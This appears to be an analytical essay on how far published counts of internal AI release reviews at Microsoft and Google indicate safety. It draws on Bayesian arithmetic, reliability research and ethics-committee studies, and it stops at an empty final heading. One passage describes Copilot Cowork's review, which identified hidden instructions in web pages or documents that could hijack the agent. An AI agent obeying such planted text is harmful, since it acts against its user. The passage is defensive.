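# What the number of internal reviews tells outsiders about the safety of an AI deployment

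## What AI companies count as an internal review

In the AI industry, an internal review is an assessment of a planned release by people the company employs or appoints. If the reviewers are satisfied, it ends in a recorded approval, called a sign-off. Large developers such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI run these reviews, and some publish how many they carried out or which committees had to agree. Outsiders such as regulators, journalists, customers and investors rarely get to read the reviews themselves. Often they have only the number or the list of committees, and must decide how far it should lower their estimate of the product's risk.

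Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts two kinds of internal review. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company carried out more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten product and feature reviews per working day. The Sensitive Uses team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, so about a quarter of them arrived in the latest year.

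### What sends a product to review

Microsoft requires a Sensitive Use review when a foreseeable use or misuse of a system could have a high impact in any of three ways. It could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with software that ranks patients for access to healthcare. It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, and Microsoft gives the example of a safety alert system in a factory. Or it could restrict people's human rights, for instance through cameras in public spaces that interfere with the right to assemble.

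A case can count as a Sensitive Use whatever type of AI it involves. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, 77% of the Sensitive Use cases in 2024 involved generative AI, and the other 23% did not. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, a voluntary disclosure on an OECD website, says that a team whose case gets this label must notify the Office of Responsible AI (the company's central policy office) and take additional governance steps.

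A recent case is Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself. It went through a Sensitive Use review because it can send emails and schedule meetings from a user's work account. The reviewers worked with the AI Red Team, staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. They listed the main risks, among them hidden instructions in a web page or document that could hijack the agent. The product team then ran tests and added safeguards. For example, Cowork must get the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's first instructions already gave permission. A limited release followed in late March 2026 and a general release in June. Microsoft does not separate the safeguards that the reviewers demanded from those the team would have built anyway, so outsiders cannot tell how much the review changed.

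The review of generative AI products covers a wider range of products. An employee answers a few factual questions about the planned product, and software then assigns requirements to match the level of risk. This sorting depends on the answers of people who want to launch the product. During the year, the company rewrote the sorting rules and added quality checks. It says it wants to fit the requirements to the launch, which is sensible, since a new button in a spreadsheet program shouldn't need as much scrutiny as a health chatbot. But this also means that one "review" can be much smaller than another. The company doesn't split the published total by risk level, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 2,500 reviews were small.

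### What the 2,500 consists of

Microsoft's wording varies within the 2026 report. In one place it writes that it "conducted pre-release reviews" for nearly 2,500 features or products, and in another that it "assessed" nearly 2,500 releases. In its most detailed description of the process, it writes that nearly 2,500 cases "were submitted to receive guidance from experts".

A submission is a case that enters the review system. The team may later withdraw it, or it may still be open when the year ends. Guidance is advice, which a team can receive without anyone deciding whether the product may launch. A sign-off is that decision. The cautious reading is that the 2,500 figure counts submissions. The company hasn't published the number of sign-offs, which may well be close to 2,500.

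Adding the 450 to the 2,500 could also count a product like Copilot Cowork twice, because it is both generative AI and a Sensitive Use. There is no figure for the overlap.

The unit of counting is also loosely defined. Microsoft counted more than 1,300 generative AI cases in calendar year 2024 and noted that a growing number involved teams putting a newer model into an existing product, adding images or sound, or extending it to more languages. One product can therefore produce several cases in a year. The total has nearly doubled since then. The increase could come from more launches, easier paperwork, splitting the same launches into more cases, or reviewing products that previously went unreviewed. Only the last of these would be a reason to think better of any particular product.

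### What is missing from the totals

In Microsoft's 2026 report, more than 30% of the Sensitive Use cases concerned agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. Of the custom systems, nearly 21% were for healthcare and the life sciences and 10% for financial services. The report gives no figures for refusals, delays, or cases in which the reviewers required a change.

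The evidence that reviews change products comes as examples. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that a Sensitive Use review ends in requirements that "often go beyond" the company's general rules. Its example is Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiology report. To align with the reviewers' requirements, the team left the feature off until a radiologist chooses to use it, and a draft cannot enter the patient's record until the radiologist has reviewed and approved it. However, "often" does not give a rate, and Microsoft chose its own examples. The three case studies of new products in its 2026 report, on Copilot Cowork, Copilot Health and a pair of image generators, all end in a release.

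Microsoft's rules forbid it from deploying other companies' AI applications in any category it has marked as restricted. There is no public record of how often this rule has stopped a deployment.

Reviewers may refuse some proposals even if no refusals are reported. Staff known as Responsible AI Champions help product teams prepare for review, so many problems may be fixed beforehand, and a weak proposal may be dropped in a meeting without a formal refusal. A low refusal rate could come from good preparation or from reviewers who approve proposals too easily. To tell which, an outsider would need at least the rate and some idea of what the reviewers saw.

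Microsoft does publish outcomes for another kind of case. Its Security Response Center, which investigates problems that people report, received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Of the cases, 28% turned out not to be vulnerabilities, 21.3% involved disclosure of information, 13% involved harm that the AI itself caused, and the rest fell into ten smaller categories. Microsoft warns that the data are noisy and good only for general trends, but readers still learn something about what the investigators concluded. Even a rough table like this for reviews before release would be more useful than the total number of reviews.

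Microsoft's 2026 report also omits the number of reviewers and the hours they spend on each case. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) put its whole responsible AI community at over 400 people, but that figure includes researchers, engineers and testers with other work to do. If fifty people reviewed 2,500 cases full time over a year, each case could get about a week of one person's time, compared with half a day if there were five reviewers.

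### Volume counts and layer counts

Microsoft's totals are volume counts, which measure how many reviews a company carried out across all its products in a period. A layer count is the number of separate reviews that one release had to pass. If 2,500 products each go through one review, the volume count is 2,500, but each product has a layer count of one. A product reviewed by five committees has a layer count of five and adds only five to the volume count.

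People easily confuse the two because both sound like "a lot of review". A hospital considering one product needs to know about the reviews of that product. The other 2,499 cases are of little use to it, except as a hint about how busy the reviewers were. The volume is more useful to a regulator looking at the whole company.

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) names the company's review bodies, so readers can use it to count the layers of review. Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, has a Launch Review forum that approves the release of models. Applications built on those models instead go through the company's launch software, a central risk review by experts, and various forums for particular kinds of application. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. AGI stands for artificial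 general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

Counting the forum, the application review and the council as three layers of review would be wrong for almost any release. The council gives the board and management its views on long-term opportunities and risks, and Google does not describe it as approving launches. Only one of these bodies approves a new model. A new application may need approval from several, and it also relies on the forum's earlier approval of the underlying model, although the forum did not assess the application itself. The number of layers therefore depends on what the company is releasing, and cannot be worked out from a list of committees alone.

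Google also reports that its Content Adversarial Red Team completed over 350 exercises in 2025. These are tests in which the team tries to make a system misbehave, as a hostile user might, and records what happens. In a review, the company uses such findings to decide whether the product can be released. A single approval can draw on hundreds of tests or, in principle, on none. The 350 exercises do not belong in either kind of count, and neither do the more than 100 operations that Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out in the same year.

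Companies also use the word "layer" for safety measures that aren't reviews. Google calls its governance "multi-layered" and shows seven elements: research, policies, testing, mitigation, launch review, monitoring and governance forums. Sign-off happens in only a couple of them. Microsoft describes three layers of safety in its image generators: filtered training data, evaluation of the model, and safeguards in the products that use it. The number of layers is therefore not the number of reviews, though the layers may do more for safety than another committee would.

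### The case for publishing counts

Counts are still useful. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the post that introduced the latest report, argues that organizations increasingly need to demonstrate that they apply responsible AI practices consistently. A count provides some evidence of this, because handling 2,500 cases a year requires an intake system, written criteria and staff. The breakdown by type shows that reviewers see agents and medical products as well as easy cases. Annual publication also lets outsiders track changes over time. If a company cut its reviewers while launching more products, it would have to publish an unfavorable number or stop publishing the figures.

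A published count of internal reviews is enough to rule out the worst possibility, that the company has no review process. Some companies may have none, so a customer choosing between a firm that publishes a count and one that publishes nothing has a reason to prefer the first. Certification is further evidence that a process exists. Several Microsoft products are certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI, and Microsoft points out that an independent third party did the checking.

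The count is weaker evidence that review covers the whole product range, because the company doesn't say how many launches should have been reviewed. A total of 2,500 reviews would be impressive if 2,500 launches needed one, but not if 5,000 did. The count also gives no information about the quality of the decisions.

### Why research ethics committees serve as the comparison

Measuring how good reviewers' decisions are requires giving several reviewers the same file and comparing their answers, or slipping in a file with known faults and seeing who notices them. Outsiders can seldom do either with company reviews, which are confidential, but such tests have been possible in medicine for decades.

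Research on people needs approval from an ethics committee before it starts. The committee can approve a study, refuse it, or demand changes first. It is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee (REC) in Britain. In 1972, the press revealed that US government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treatment for syphilis for decades to study the disease. Two years later, Congress passed the National Research Act, which gave the American system its legal form.

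A large medical trial runs at many hospitals, and for a long time each hospital's committee had to approve it separately. Researchers could therefore compare dozens of committees' decisions on the same plan. These comparisons provide evidence on how much reviewers agree, what they overlook and what an extra review adds.

The comparison is imperfect, because a company's review can be stronger than an ethics committee's in some respects and weaker in others. An ethics committee judges a plan. It reads the protocol (the written design of the study), the consent form and any earlier results, but it usually has no test results from a finished system. People who review AI systems often do. Before Microsoft released its second image generator, for example, staff checked more than 2,000 of its pictures by hand. With such results, a company's reviewers should catch more than an ethics committee does,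 provided the tests covered the right problems.

American federal rules require an IRB to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution, and they bar members with a conflicting interest from taking part in the decision. By contrast, an AI company can put anyone it likes on an internal review. Microsoft lists a good range of backgrounds on its Sensitive Uses team, from law and social science to cybersecurity. The team can also call on further specialists, but those specialists come from Microsoft's own research, policy and engineering organizations.

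What is being reviewed also differs. A trial has a set number of participants who have agreed to take part, while a chatbot may reach millions of people within weeks, and its maker can replace the model inside it a few months later. For these reasons, a percentage from the research on ethics committees is only a starting estimate for the same percentage at an AI company. Outsiders can adjust it up or down based on what the company discloses about its reviewers and what they saw.

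## How to calculate what approvals are worth as evidence

An approval is evidence of safety only if reviewers approve a larger share of safe releases than of unsafe ones. If a committee approves everything, its approval of a particular release provides no evidence. Approvals from real committees provide some, and how much depends on the share of safe releases they approve and the share of unsafe releases they approve (their miss rate).

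A hypothetical company has 1,000 candidate releases, of which 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. An unsafe release has a fault so serious that it shouldn't go out as it stands. The reviewers eventually approve every safe release. Splitting releases into safe and unsafe is crude, because real risk comes in degrees, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

### The updating rule

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 proposed releases once each, 100 of them are unsafe, and the reviewers approve all 900 safe ones. If the reviewers miss 20% of the unsafe releases, they also approve 20 of those. The chance that an approved release is unsafe is then 20 in 920, or 2.2%, down from 10% before the review. If they miss 90% instead, they approve 90 unsafe releases, and the chance only falls to 9.1%. Either way, the company can truthfully report that everything it released passed an internal review.

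The general rule is easiest to write in odds, which here means the number of unsafe releases for each safe one. Before review the odds are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A review cuts the 100 down to the unsafe releases that win approval, and the 900 down to the safe ones that do. So:

odds of "unsafe" after approval = odds before × miss rate ÷ share of safe systems approved

With the better reviewers, the odds are 1/9 × 0.2 ÷ 1, or about 0.022. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, which is again 2.2%. The rule for updating the odds is called Bayes' theorem.

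The likelihood ratio is the probability that the reviewers approve a system if it is safe, divided by the probability that they approve it if it is unsafe (their miss rate). It is 5 for the reviewers with the 20% miss rate (100% divided by 20%) and about 1.1 for those with the 90% miss rate. An approval divides the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

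The share of safe systems approved matters because a committee can be strict without being able to tell safe releases from unsafe ones. A committee that refuses 80% of releases at random would approve only 20 of the 100 unsafe ones, the same miss rate as the good reviewers, but it would also approve only 180 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 200 releases it approved, 20 would be unsafe, which is the same 10% as before the review.

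The chance that an approved release is unsafe also depends on the starting figure, which is the share of candidate releases that are unsafe. An approval from the good reviewers would leave a 17% chance that a release is unsafe if half of the candidates were unsafe, but a 0.2% chance if only 1% were. An outsider can't get the starting figure from a count of reviews and has to estimate it from other evidence, such as what the product does and how the company's earlier products turned out.

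### Adding more reviews

If several reviewers must all approve a product and their mistakes are independent, their miss rates multiply. Five reviews that each miss 90% of unsafe cases would together let through 0.9^5, or 59%, of them. The invented company would then release 59 unsafe products among 959, or 6.2%, compared with 2.2% after one review with a 20% miss rate. It would take sixteen of the weak reviews to match that one, since fifteen still let through slightly more than 20% of unsafe cases. Customers therefore can't tell from the number of reviews alone whether a product with five is safer than a product with one.

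In theory, five of the good reviews together let through only 0.03% of unsafe cases, which lowers the chance that an approved release is unsafe to 0.004%, or about one in 28,000.

This number is not credible because it assumes that after four careful reviewers have all missed a fault, the fifth still has an 80% chance of finding it. Such a fault is probably hard to see, so the fifth reviewer is likely to miss it too.

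### What dependence does to the sum

Dependence is how much more likely a second reviewer is to miss a fault if the first one missed it. The standard formulas for it come from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Sandia National Laboratories, 1983), written to help analysts estimate how often plant operators make mistakes. If the same confusion can cause errors in two successive actions, multiplying their error rates underestimates how often both errors occur. The handbook therefore defines five levels of dependence, each with a formula for how often the second action fails once the first has failed.

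The formulas also apply to reviews if N is the miss rate of a reviewer working alone. The last two columns of the table show the chance that a release is unsafe after five reviewers in a row have approved it, if that chance was 10% before the reviews.

| Dependence | Next reviewer's miss rate | If N = 20% | After five reviews, N = 20% | After five reviews, N = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 0.004% | 6.2% |
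| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 24% | 0.007% | 6.3% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 31% | 0.02% | 6.5% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 60% | 0.29% | 7.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 2.2% | 9.1% |

At high dependence, the first good reviewer lets 20 of the 100 unsafe releases through. The second would miss 20% of unsafe releases if working alone, but misses 60% of these 20 and lets 12 through. After the fifth review, 2.6 unsafe releases remain among about 903 approved, or 0.29%, which is about eighty times the figure for independent reviewers. At complete dependence, the last four reviewers add nothing, and the chance that an approved release is unsafe stays at 2.2%, the same as after the first review.

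Dependence hardly matters for the weak reviewers. They miss so much on their own that the last column stays between 6.2% and 9.1% at every level of dependence. An outsider therefore needs to find out how a company's reviewers work together only if the reviewers turn out to be good.

In 1980, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an interim draft of the handbook that uses a tax return to explain how to choose a level of dependence. If someone checks a column of figures by adding it from top to bottom again, the dependence between the work and the check is high. If they add it from bottom to top instead, the dependence is low but not zero, because a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8 can cause the same mistake in both directions. If they wait a day and redo the return from scratch, the arithmetic is essentially independent, but they will probably misread an ambiguous instruction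 the same way again. According to the draft, complete dependence between two people working on the same job is unusual, but zero dependence is even more unusual.

A company's second committee is in the top-to-bottom position if it reads the first committee's summary and checks that the reasoning is consistent. It would be closer to the other position if it started from the raw test results and used its own method.

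The formulas look more exact than they are. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the handbook, whose method is called THERP, gave no documented basis for its values and recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for four decades. According to the 1980 draft, the values were chosen because they gave believable answers. The three middle levels were first placed a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way between independence and certainty, but this was dropped because it put low dependence too far from independence.

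Yang and Park tried to measure dependence instead, using students who operated a simulated reactor. On the handbook's scale, where high dependence is 50%, eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Each figure is based on only 12 to 16 runs and one or two double failures, and the same student performed both actions, so the results can't show how two committees behave. They do suggest that no single level of dependence will fit every pair of checks. The 0.29% in the table is best read as one point in a range from 0.004% to 2.2%.

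Research on double-checking gives some reason to favor the upper end of that range. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) identified nine studies from outside healthcare, on aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Complete dependence would produce this result, but nine studies, most of only fair quality, are weak evidence for a general rule.

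How people carry out the second check may explain part of it. A review by the consultancy Human Reliability, *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024), describes a hospital study by Westbrook and colleagues in which staff followed a double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only 1% of the checks were independent. When one checker tells the other what to expect, the second tends to confirm it.

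Separating the checkers helps. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Their answers were more accurate when they checked independently than when they checked together.

### Separate teams that make the same mistake

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, a method that some engineers in the 1970s and 1980s hoped would make critical software more reliable. Several teams write the same program, and the finished versions vote on each answer. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

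Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program they trusted.

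Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code.

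The overlap in failures varied widely between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. Yet that Irvine program failed on fewer than one in a thousand of the full million inputs. A reviewer with that record would look excellent but would be useless as a second check on that particular colleague. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any Virginia program.

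Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give a wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused the shared faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove one-off slips and leave the misunderstandings that many people share. If the second explanation is right, the fifth review in a series is weaker evidence than it seems, because the faults that reach it have already survived four reviews.

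Supporters of N-version programming attacked the paper, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misstating what Knight and Leveson had done. The pair had tested only students, on one small program, and they said that voting might still be worthwhile, though less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently.

Later work with AI programmers also found that variety helped but didn't make failures independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI agents from several companies and tested the 48 programs that passed the first screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence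 in LLM-Generated Code*, used twelve AI models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected under independence. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the share was below 30%.

A committee can ask questions and change its mind, which none of these programs could do, so the percentages don't apply to committees. But keeping reviewers apart also doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

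### Faults that no reviewer can see

The handbook's formulas can overstate the value of a long chain of approvals. Under these formulas, each new good reviewer catches 40% of the remaining unsafe releases, even at high dependence. Ten approvals would reduce the chance of an unsafe release to 0.02%, and twenty would make it negligible. This can't be right if the reviewers share a blind spot, meaning that none of them can see certain faults because none was given the evidence that would show them.

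The NRC's tax example includes a case in which someone gives an accounting firm a false but believable record of expenses. However often the firm checks its arithmetic, the return will still be wrong. An AI company would be in the same position if five committees all read the same test report, and the tests never covered long conversations, where the product goes wrong.

Suppose that 10 of the invented company's 100 unsafe releases have a fault of this kind. A good reviewer still misses 20 in total, the ten hidden ones plus ten of the other 90. A second reviewer, otherwise independent, misses the ten hidden ones and about one more, which leaves 11 unsafe releases among 911 approved, or 1.2%. A third reviewer lowers the share to about 1.1%. That is the minimum, ten unsafe releases among 910, because every reviewer misses the same ten, so a fiftieth approval adds no evidence. Giving the existing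 reviewers the evidence to see half of the hidden faults would halve the minimum to about 0.55%.

Comparing only two reviewers therefore wouldn't distinguish the example from the handbook's high level of dependence. In the example, the second reviewer misses 56% of the cases that the first missed, close to the handbook's 60%. But the third misses 91% of the cases that got past both, and the fourth misses 99% of what is left. After five reviews, the answer would be 1.1% in the example and 0.29% at the handbook's high level.

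The draft handbook works through a real task with the same structure. A technician uses one set of test equipment to calibrate three instruments, and has a 1 in 100 chance of setting the equipment up wrongly. If the three errors were independent, each with that probability, all three instruments would be wrong once in a million times. The draft estimates once in a thousand, because a bad setup spoils all three calibrations unless the technician gets suspicious.

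A floor also shows up in the experiment by Ron and colleagues. They formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and over two thirds of the groups never failed. The worst groups, though, all stuck at 419 failures. Many agents had made the same geometrical error, drawing a circle through three points when the specification needed the smallest circle that would contain them. Two programs with that error outvote a third without it. (Reviews are more forgiving here, as one objection can be enough to stop a release.)

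Nuclear analysts now set a minimum for the estimated probability that several actions will all fail. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the electric power industry's research institute that looks for a specific cause that could defeat several actions at once. The method also adds a minimum probability for causes the analysts failed to think of, so that multiplying the separate failure probabilities can't produce an absurdly small number. An outsider reading a list of approvals can do the same. However many committees approved the deployment, the estimated chance that they all missed a problem shouldn't fall below the chance that they all lacked the same piece of evidence.

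### When a higher count is bad news

So far every extra review has helped at least a little, because we assumed that the releases were alike and that all the reviewers had to agree. Either assumption may be false in a real company.

Companies give their riskier products more review, as Microsoft does with its Sensitive Uses. Suppose the invented company's 1,000 releases consist of 800 ordinary ones, of which 5% are unsafe, and 200 high-risk ones, of which 30% are unsafe, so there are still 100 unsafe releases in all. An ordinary release gets one good review, and a high-risk release gets three with high dependence between them. Among approved releases, 1.0% of the ordinary ones and 3.0% of the high-risk ones are unsafe. A customer who knows only the number of reviews, and so chooses a product with three approvals over a product with one, gets a product that is three times as likely to be unsafe.

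With only one review, 7.9% of the approved high-risk releases would have been unsafe, and the extra reviews lowered that share. But the review count is higher because the danger was higher, and an outsider who doesn't know this may draw the wrong conclusion from the count.

Objections also raise the number of reviews. *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, from the National Academies, summarizes Chlebowski's 1984 study of a year's decisions by one teaching hospital's IRB. The IRB deferred 13 new protocols. Four were dropped, and the other nine were approved when they came back. Those nine went through at least two reviews because the IRB had found something wrong the first time. A count of reviews doesn't distinguish a second review prompted by an objection from one planned for every protocol, though the researchers may have fixed the problems and made the nine as sound as the rest.

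The worst case is a company that has three boards but needs the approval of only one. If each good board independently approves 20% of unsafe cases, all three refuse an unsafe case 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and it gets through the other 49%. The chance that an approved release is unsafe is then 5.1%, more than double the 2.2% for a company with a single board. If all three boards had to approve, it would be 0.09%. All of these companies might describe their process as review by up to three boards, so an outsider needs to know how many boards must approve a release to interpret the number of reviews.

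Asking one board repeatedly has the same effect as asking several boards if a team may resubmit an unchanged product until it is approved and each review is independent. If each review has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe product, three attempts raise the chance of at least one approval to 49%. Disagreement between reviewers, which is common among ethics committees, makes shopping around more likely to succeed. If three boards always make the same mistakes, asking the second and third leaves an unsafe product's chance of approval at 20%.

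The number of reviews can also rise because the company is launching more products, which is one possible reason Microsoft's total grew. If the hypothetical company went from 1,000 candidate releases to 2,500, with the same mix of safe and unsafe products and the same single good review for each, it would release 50 unsafe products instead of 20.

### What a high approval rate leaves open

The miss rate matters a lot, but outsiders can't infer it from the approval rate alone. A company whose reviewers approve everything may be rubber-stamping its deployments, but a 100% approval rate doesn't prove that it is.

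The invented company could have a 100% approval rate and no refusals on record in two different ways. In the first, the reviewers find the fault in 80 of the 100 unsafe releases, and the product teams repair all 80 before the reviewers approve them. All 1,000 releases go out, and 20 of them, or 2%, are unsafe. In the second, the reviewers approve all 1,000 releases on the first day, and 100 of them, or 10%, are unsafe.

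Real data from Chlebowski's hospital committee show the same difficulty. The committee considered 168 new protocols over the year and rejected none. It approved 27.9% without comment and 64.4% with a comment, and deferred the other 7.7%. Its members were unanimous in 97% of cases.

These figures fit careful revision as well as they fit rubber-stamping. Over 92% of the protocols passed the first time, which might mean that members went along with the chair. But the committee deferred protocols for substantial reasons, including designs that weren't likely to answer the research question, lay members' worries about whether participants had enough protection, and major problems with the consent form. Its comments on the 64.4% may also have led to real repairs.

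Suppose that 10% of the 168 protocols, about 17, had a serious fault when they were submitted. If the comments and deferrals dealt with all 17, the committee missed none. If the comments were about spelling and the 13 deferred protocols happened to be sound, it missed all 17. Neither extreme is likely, given the reasons for the deferrals, but the published totals are consistent with both and with anything in between. To measure the miss rate, someone has to know beforehand which cases are faulty, as US government investigators did when they secretly tested ethics committees by sending them a made-up study.

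Such committees normally seem to refuse few projects. In a 1987 survey by Cleary, also in the National Academies' summary, heads of political science departments reported 159 protocols cleared without change, 22 cleared after changes and none denied. Committees differ much more in how many changes they ask for. Barber and colleagues surveyed 300 biomedical committees in 1969 and found that 34% had never modified or rejected any project. Gray and colleagues found that committees at 61 institutions in the mid-1970s had modified half of the projects or asked for more information about them. The National Academies had no way to judge the quality of these studies, but good preparation alone is unlikely to explain why a committee has never changed anything.

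So the share of cases that reviewers changed is more useful than the share they approved, though a change may not be an improvement. Gray and colleagues also found that committees most often asked for changes to the consent form, which tells participants what they are agreeing to. On average, the revised forms scored no better than the originals for readability or completeness.

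## How often ethics committees disagree about the same study

When one committee approves a study plan and another refuses it, at least one of them is wrong, unless reasonable people could disagree about the plan. Comparing decisions can therefore show that reviewers make mistakes even if nobody knows which decision was correct.

England suits this kind of comparison because its Health Research Authority oversees 67 research ethics committees under one set of procedures. A few times a year it sends the same application to many of them and compares the minutes of their meetings. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyzed two of these exercises and a third test in which the committees didn't know anyone was comparing them.

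In the table, a provisional opinion means that the researchers must make changes or answer questions before the committee decides.

| Study under review | Committees | Opinions | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavorable | 0.23 |
| Sleep box for newborns | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavorable | 0.35 |
| Milk feeds during blood transfusions in premature babies | 12 | 9 favorable, 3 unfavorable (final) | 0.32 |

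No committee in the first two exercises approved the study as it stood. In the herbal medicine exercise, nine committees asked for changes and six rejected the study, but Trace and Kolstoe couldn't tell from the minutes why the decisions differed. The reasons for rejection were clearer in the second exercise, which concerned a box meant to let babies sleep safely beside their parents. Five committees rejected that study because they thought it might be unsafe or objected to including vulnerable young mothers.

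These two splits probably exaggerate how often committees would differ in their final decisions. The committees couldn't question the researchers, and a conversation might have turned some refusals into approvals. They also knew it was an exercise, and Trace and Kolstoe suspected that this made some committees try too hard and others hurry on to their real applications.

### The mystery shopper trial

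The third test came closer to an ordinary review. Premature babies often need blood transfusions, and doctors disagree about whether to stop milk feeds during one, because either choice might raise the risk of a serious gut disease. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) describes a plan to compare the two practices by assigning about 4,500 babies at random to one or the other. Both were already common in British hospitals.

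The planned WHEAT trial had four features that would make it cheaper or help it recruit. The researchers would take their data from existing electronic records. The information sheet for parents would be only two pages long, and it would mention that babies might benefit from being in the trial. Consent would be opt-out, so a baby would be enrolled unless the parents objected.

The HRA asked 88 committees whether they would take part in a blind comparison at some point, and 27 agreed. Gale and colleagues sent the same application to 12 of these. Four committee coordinators noticed the duplicates and agreed to keep quiet, so the members never knew. The researchers attended six of the meetings and were available by telephone for the other six. They gave every committee the same information and defended the four features, but accepted other changes.

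Of the twelve committees that reviewed the trial, one refused it outright. The other eleven asked for written answers, after which nine approved it and two refused. All three refusals were about opt-out consent. Ten committees raised concerns about the mention of a possible benefit, and nine about the consent process. Only one questioned the short information sheet, and none objected to the use of electronic records.

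Even committees that reached the same verdict asked for different changes. One had no concerns about consent but told the researchers to delete a sentence about the benefits of taking part. Another accepted that sentence but wanted staff to document the whole consent discussion in the baby's paper notes. The researchers' written replies ranged from 164 to 5,227 words.

All 12 committees had volunteered to be compared, and 61 others had declined. If the volunteers were more confident in their work than those that declined, a random sample of committees might have disagreed more.

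### What the consistency score measures

Trace and Kolstoe measured how much the committees' concerns overlapped. They sorted the comments in the minutes into themes, such as data protection or recruitment methods, and counted a theme as a top theme if more than half of the committees raised it. A committee's score is the share of the themes it raised that were top themes. A score of 1 means that all of its themes were top themes, and a score of 0 means that none were.

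In the herbal medicine exercise, the 15 committees raised 130 themes between them, and only eight were top themes. On average, 23% of the themes a committee raised were top themes. Only one committee in the three exercises had a share above half, with six top themes out of the ten it raised.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean the review was bad, however. In the herbal medicine exercise, one committee raised nine themes, including four of the eight top themes, and scored 0.44. Another raised 37, including seven of the top themes, and scored 0.19. The second committee covered more of what its peers thought important but got less than half the score because it also raised thirty other themes. Its score would be the same whether those were all trivial or one of them was a danger that every other committee had missed.

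Trace and Kolstoe suggest that the herbal medicine study got the lowest average because it was especially contentious. Some of the gap may come from how they counted themes. Their top themes for the sleep box include four that exactly half of the 20 committees raised, not more than half. Without those four, the sleep box average would fall from 0.35 to roughly 0.27, not far above the 0.23 for herbal medicine.

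### Why flat contradictions are rare

Earlier surveys also found that committees often differed but seldom reached opposite decisions. In 2007, Edwards, Stone and Swift collected 26 reports of discrepancies between ethics committees. Only five of them described some committees approving what others rejected. Abbott and Grady's 2011 review of 43 studies of American committees found ample evidence of inconsistency, but no study that measured whether review was effective. Citing both works, Trace and Kolstoe write that committees are fairly consistent in their final opinions but often inconsistent in their reasons.

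A high rate of agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because committees that rarely reject applications will rarely disagree. If two committees each approved 98% of applications independently and at random, they would reach the same verdict 96% of the time (0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02). Azilagbetor, Shaw and Elger (2024), in *Animal Research Regulation*, cite figures on animal experiments from several European countries, including Britain, France and Germany, in which reviewers rejected no applications. Committees that reject nothing always agree, so their agreement doesn't show whether applicants are well prepared or reviewers let everything through.

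The better test is whether committees agree more often than they would by chance.

### 150 animal studies, reviewed twice

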